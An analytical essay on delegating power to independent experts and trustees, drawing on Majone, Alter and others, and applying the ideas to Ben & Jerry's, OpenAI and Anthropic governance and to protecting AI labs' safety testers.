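Majone describes two main reasons for delegating. One is to save effort, since legislators have little time and find it harder to agree as a law becomes more detailed. The other is to make a commitment credible. No legislature can bind the next one, so people have reason to doubt any promise that will later become inconvenient.

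Suppose a water pipeline costs €100 million to build and €2 million a year to run, and a government promises to allow prices that will bring in €10 million a year. Once the pipeline exists, the company will keep it running for anything above €2 million. The government could then please voters by cutting the company's income to €3 million. A company that foresees this will not build the pipeline, so the government itself may gain by giving control of prices to a regulator it cannot easily overrule. Nearly 30 American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and Majone cites historians who think the aim was to stop cities from imposing rules that would discourage investment.

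Ministers can also be tempted to interfere over smaller matters. Majone reports that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, allegedly resigned because of pressure from a minister who did not want the authority to set strict limits for a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

A regulator who gave in to politicians' requests could not make their promises credible. In *Two Logics of Delegation*, Majone (2001) therefore advised politicians who want to be believed to appoint someone whose values visibly differ from their own, and then not to interfere. The difference in aims is the reason for the appointment, although in cheap-talk models it makes advice less useful.

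Lawmakers do not always follow this advice. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation and tried to separate the powers the European Commission received for credibility from those it received for efficiency. To his surprise, legal constraints were generally more common on the powers received for credibility, where Majone's argument calls for more freedom. Lawmakers may have been reluctant to give up control, or thought that detailed limits would make a commitment more believable.

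### The same refusal under two mandates

In *Agents or Trustees?*, Alter (2008) uses Majone's distinction between agents and trustees to explain why international courts sometimes rule against powerful governments. A principal chooses an agent who shares its views and expects the agent to interpret instructions as it would. By contrast, it chooses trustees for their personal or professional reputation, lets them decide by their own judgement or professional standards, and asks them to serve a beneficiary other than itself.

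Suppose engineers refuse to let trains into a tunnel until they have replaced its ventilation fans. The minister has heard their reasons and wants to open the tunnel anyway. If the ministry hired the engineers to prepare the tunnel and kept the decision about acceptable risk for itself, they are making the minister's decision. They may argue or resign, but blocking the trains is disloyal.

Now suppose a law makes the same engineers inspectors and tells them to decide, on the passengers' behalf, when trains may run. If they believe the fans are dangerous, they must refuse, and giving way to the minister would betray the passengers. Their evidence and opinions could be identical in both cases. (Neither mandate would allow them to hide the danger.)

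Alter quotes Robert Keohane and Ruth Grant's test for judging trustees. Trustees can defend an unpopular decision by showing that they had the authority to make it and that it served the purposes for which they received that authority. The principal's displeasure does not by itself show that they abused their power.

Many mandates are less clear than these two. Alter treats agents and trustees as the ends of a continuum. A body can move towards the trustee end by building its own reputation, as Carpenter's agencies did. In effect, David Nutt and the Home Secretary who dismissed him disagreed about where a drugs adviser stood on that continuum.

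An oversight body may also stretch its mandate. Alter (2008) distinguishes between delegation that binds other people and delegation that binds the government itself. In her view, courts rarely exceed their mandates, but they do so when they turn power to bind others into power to bind the government. A panel appointed to inspect tunnel contractors would do something similar if it began to veto the minister's transport policy. The minister could fairly object, even if the panel's judgement was sound.

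### Guardians who answer to nobody

Critics usually say that company trustees will give way to investors, founders and employees. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that trustees may also do too much. They studied what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. They know of only three companies where such guardians had a mission in sharp conflict with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that in the first two, the guardians harmed or endangered investors and also defeated their own purpose.

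When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the 11 directors would choose their own successors. The board protected the social mission and the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their quarrels private for two decades. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory.

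In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and not to renew the Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories. After Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025, the new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

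Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI, where the directors failed to remove Altman in 2023 and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start rival companies.

Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the board's announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, so it is unclear how much of the loss the announcement caused. The directors also won some concessions. In a settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides have since gone to court over whether Unilever kept these promises.

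The directors failed to end the sales because Unilever still had enough power to get round them. Someone who shared the directors' aims could conclude that the directors needed more power, not less. Fried and Reiter are also generalising from two failures, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the Ben & Jerry's board exceeded its mandate. The agreement with Unilever protected the company's "historical" social mission, which concerned issues such as sustainability and charity, and the company's articles called that mission nonpartisan. But the board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. If Fried and Reiter are right about the mandate, the board fails Keohane and Grant's test, and the case is better evidence against vague missions than against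 independence. They acknowledge that self-appointment alone need not cause conflict. The trustees who control Hershey, the chocolate company, choose their own successors, but their duty is to fund a school from the company's profits, so their interests are close to those of other investors.

How much investors should lose to protect other people is a question of values. OpenAI had told its investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that its mission came before profit. Fried and Reiter accept that harming investors does not by itself mean an arrangement has failed, so their case depends on the claim that guardians also damage the mission. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI's present guardians are good for society, but they doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can achieve much, because rivals will take up the profitable projects those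 companies abandon.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust that elects most of the board. They expect this threat to discourage the trustees from making unreasonable decisions, and they think shareholders would be unlikely to use the power if humanity were really in danger. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the public has much more to lose than the shareholders if it is wrong. They admit that the arrangement makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little.

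### The case for more insulation

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) drew almost the opposite lesson from OpenAI's crisis, arguing that a board cannot check a chief executive if the people who inform the board depend on that executive. When he wrote, OpenAI's Preparedness Team looked for dangerous capabilities in new models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. If the team found a danger, the group could decide it was not a real problem.

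Caputo proposed protecting members of both groups from dismissal, requiring the board to approve their appointments, and paying for their work from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. He took these ideas from American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the Federal Trade Commission. He conceded that the changes would slow decisions and use money that could otherwise go towards beneficial products. He also thought companies would still need outside regulation.

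One of his two models has since lost its protection. The law had allowed presidents to dismiss the trade commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the Supreme Court struck down this limit by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). In Alter's terms, Roberts saw them as agents. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress may limit the reasons for dismissal, which would allow such officials to be trustees.

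The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so companies can still give safety staff secure contracts. But a company can often change these protections later, unless a law or an outside authority prevents it.

Caputo's argument depends on the factual claim that employees with secure jobs would report dangers that others would play down. He supports this claim by analogy with government agencies rather than with evidence from companies. His argument also depends on the value judgement that the public good should come before profit. He points out that this principle is in the leading developers' own charters.

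His proposal conflicts less with Fried and Reiter's argument than it appears. They worry about guardians who make the final decisions, while he mainly wants to protect the people who test models and warn the board. A company could make its testers hard to fire and still let investors replace the directors who act on the testers' warnings. Whether investors should have that power depends on how much one trusts them with other people's safety.

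### Rules for overruling experts

Majone thinks that overruling an independent body should be "neither too easy nor too difficult". A body that politicians can overrule with almost no difficulty is not really independent, but one that is nearly impossible to overrule may lose legitimacy. He considered the European Central Bank close to the second extreme, because changing its status generally requires a treaty amendment that every member state accepts.

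German merger law, as Majone described it in 1998, lies between the two. If the Cartel Office prohibits a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it. The minister must weigh the office's judgement against the merger's benefits to the whole economy, and must also get an opinion from the Monopoly Commission, another independent body. Ministers rarely overruled the office, because doing so was politically damaging and everyone could see it. One minister did allow Daimler-Benz to merge with the aerospace company MBB, despite objections from the office and the commission's president.

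A rule that allows removal only for cause protects experts from punishment, but it does not determine whose view prevails. Leaders can also work around it, as Ben & Jerry's new parent company did by imposing a term limit. The importance of job security is hard to measure. Alter notes that some scholars consider the European Court of Justice dependent on governments because its judges need reappointment, while others consider it independent because changing European rules requires unanimity.

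The two sides can also appeal to a third party, but its ruling may settle a narrow question without ending the wider conflict. Under the Ben & Jerry's settlement, the board's chair could choose which groups received the $5 million, and Unilever could not unreasonably withhold its consent. When Unilever rejected her first choices, an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. She then chose two other groups, Unilever refused again, and the board sued.

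At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to this role, since they can apparently intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect its mission. Fried and Reiter suspect the attorneys general may lack the will, means or political strength to intervene effectively.

### One dispute under two rules

The other two rules, a duty to publish and a right to delay, work best in different kinds of dispute. Suppose the tunnel is due to open in June and the engineers want a two-month smoke test first. They think there is a 10% chance of a serious fault in the ventilation, while the minister thinks the chance is 2%. Both agree on these points:

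- Each month of delay costs €5 million.
- Opening the tunnel with the fault would cost €200 million more than repairing it first.
- The test would find any serious fault.

The engineers estimate that a €10 million test would save an average of €20 million, but the minister estimates that it would save only €4 million.

Under the first rule, the engineers must publish their advice, and the minister must publish reasons for rejecting it. The minister can still open the tunnel in June but has to explain why 10% is too high, and other engineers can check the explanation. Majone calls giving reasons the simplest and most effective way to make regulators more accountable, because it exposes their decisions to public debate, expert review and the courts. Giving reasons has to be a duty because regulators can be safer saying nothing. Majone quotes the economist Cento Veljanovski's view that English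 law encouraged regulators not to give reasons, since this prevented courts from reviewing their decisions. But publication will not stop a minister who is prepared to accept the criticism.

Under the second rule, the engineers can postpone the opening once, for two months, after which the minister decides. They run the test. If they find a fault, the minister will also want to repair it. If they do not, the tunnel opens in August. The rule saves an average of €10 million if the engineers are right about the odds and loses €6 million if the minister is right. With a full veto, the engineers could have kept the tunnel closed even if the test found no fault.

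The engineers lose nothing by using the delay, so they may use it too often. Allowing them only two delays a year would give them a reason to save both for serious dangers. It would also make their objections more informative, because using up a scarce delay is more convincing than issuing another warning.

The result changes if the two sides agree about the facts. Suppose both accept that the chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 5,000 each year, but disagree about whether to spend a year building another escape shaft. A two-month delay would cost €10 million, and they would learn nothing from it. Publication would be more useful, because voters can judge how much risk the minister is willing to accept for them without understanding ventilation.

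In a company, publication has less force because the public cannot vote out the chief executive. A delay could help if the experts can use the time to run a test that might change the leaders' minds. A right to advance notice is weaker than a power to delay. Anthropic's trust gets five days' notice of certain major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter, but cannot veto them. If a company's leaders and experts agree about a model's dangers but disagree about how much risk the public should bear, an appeal to a public authority could give the decision to someone who answers to the public, which neither publication nor delay does.
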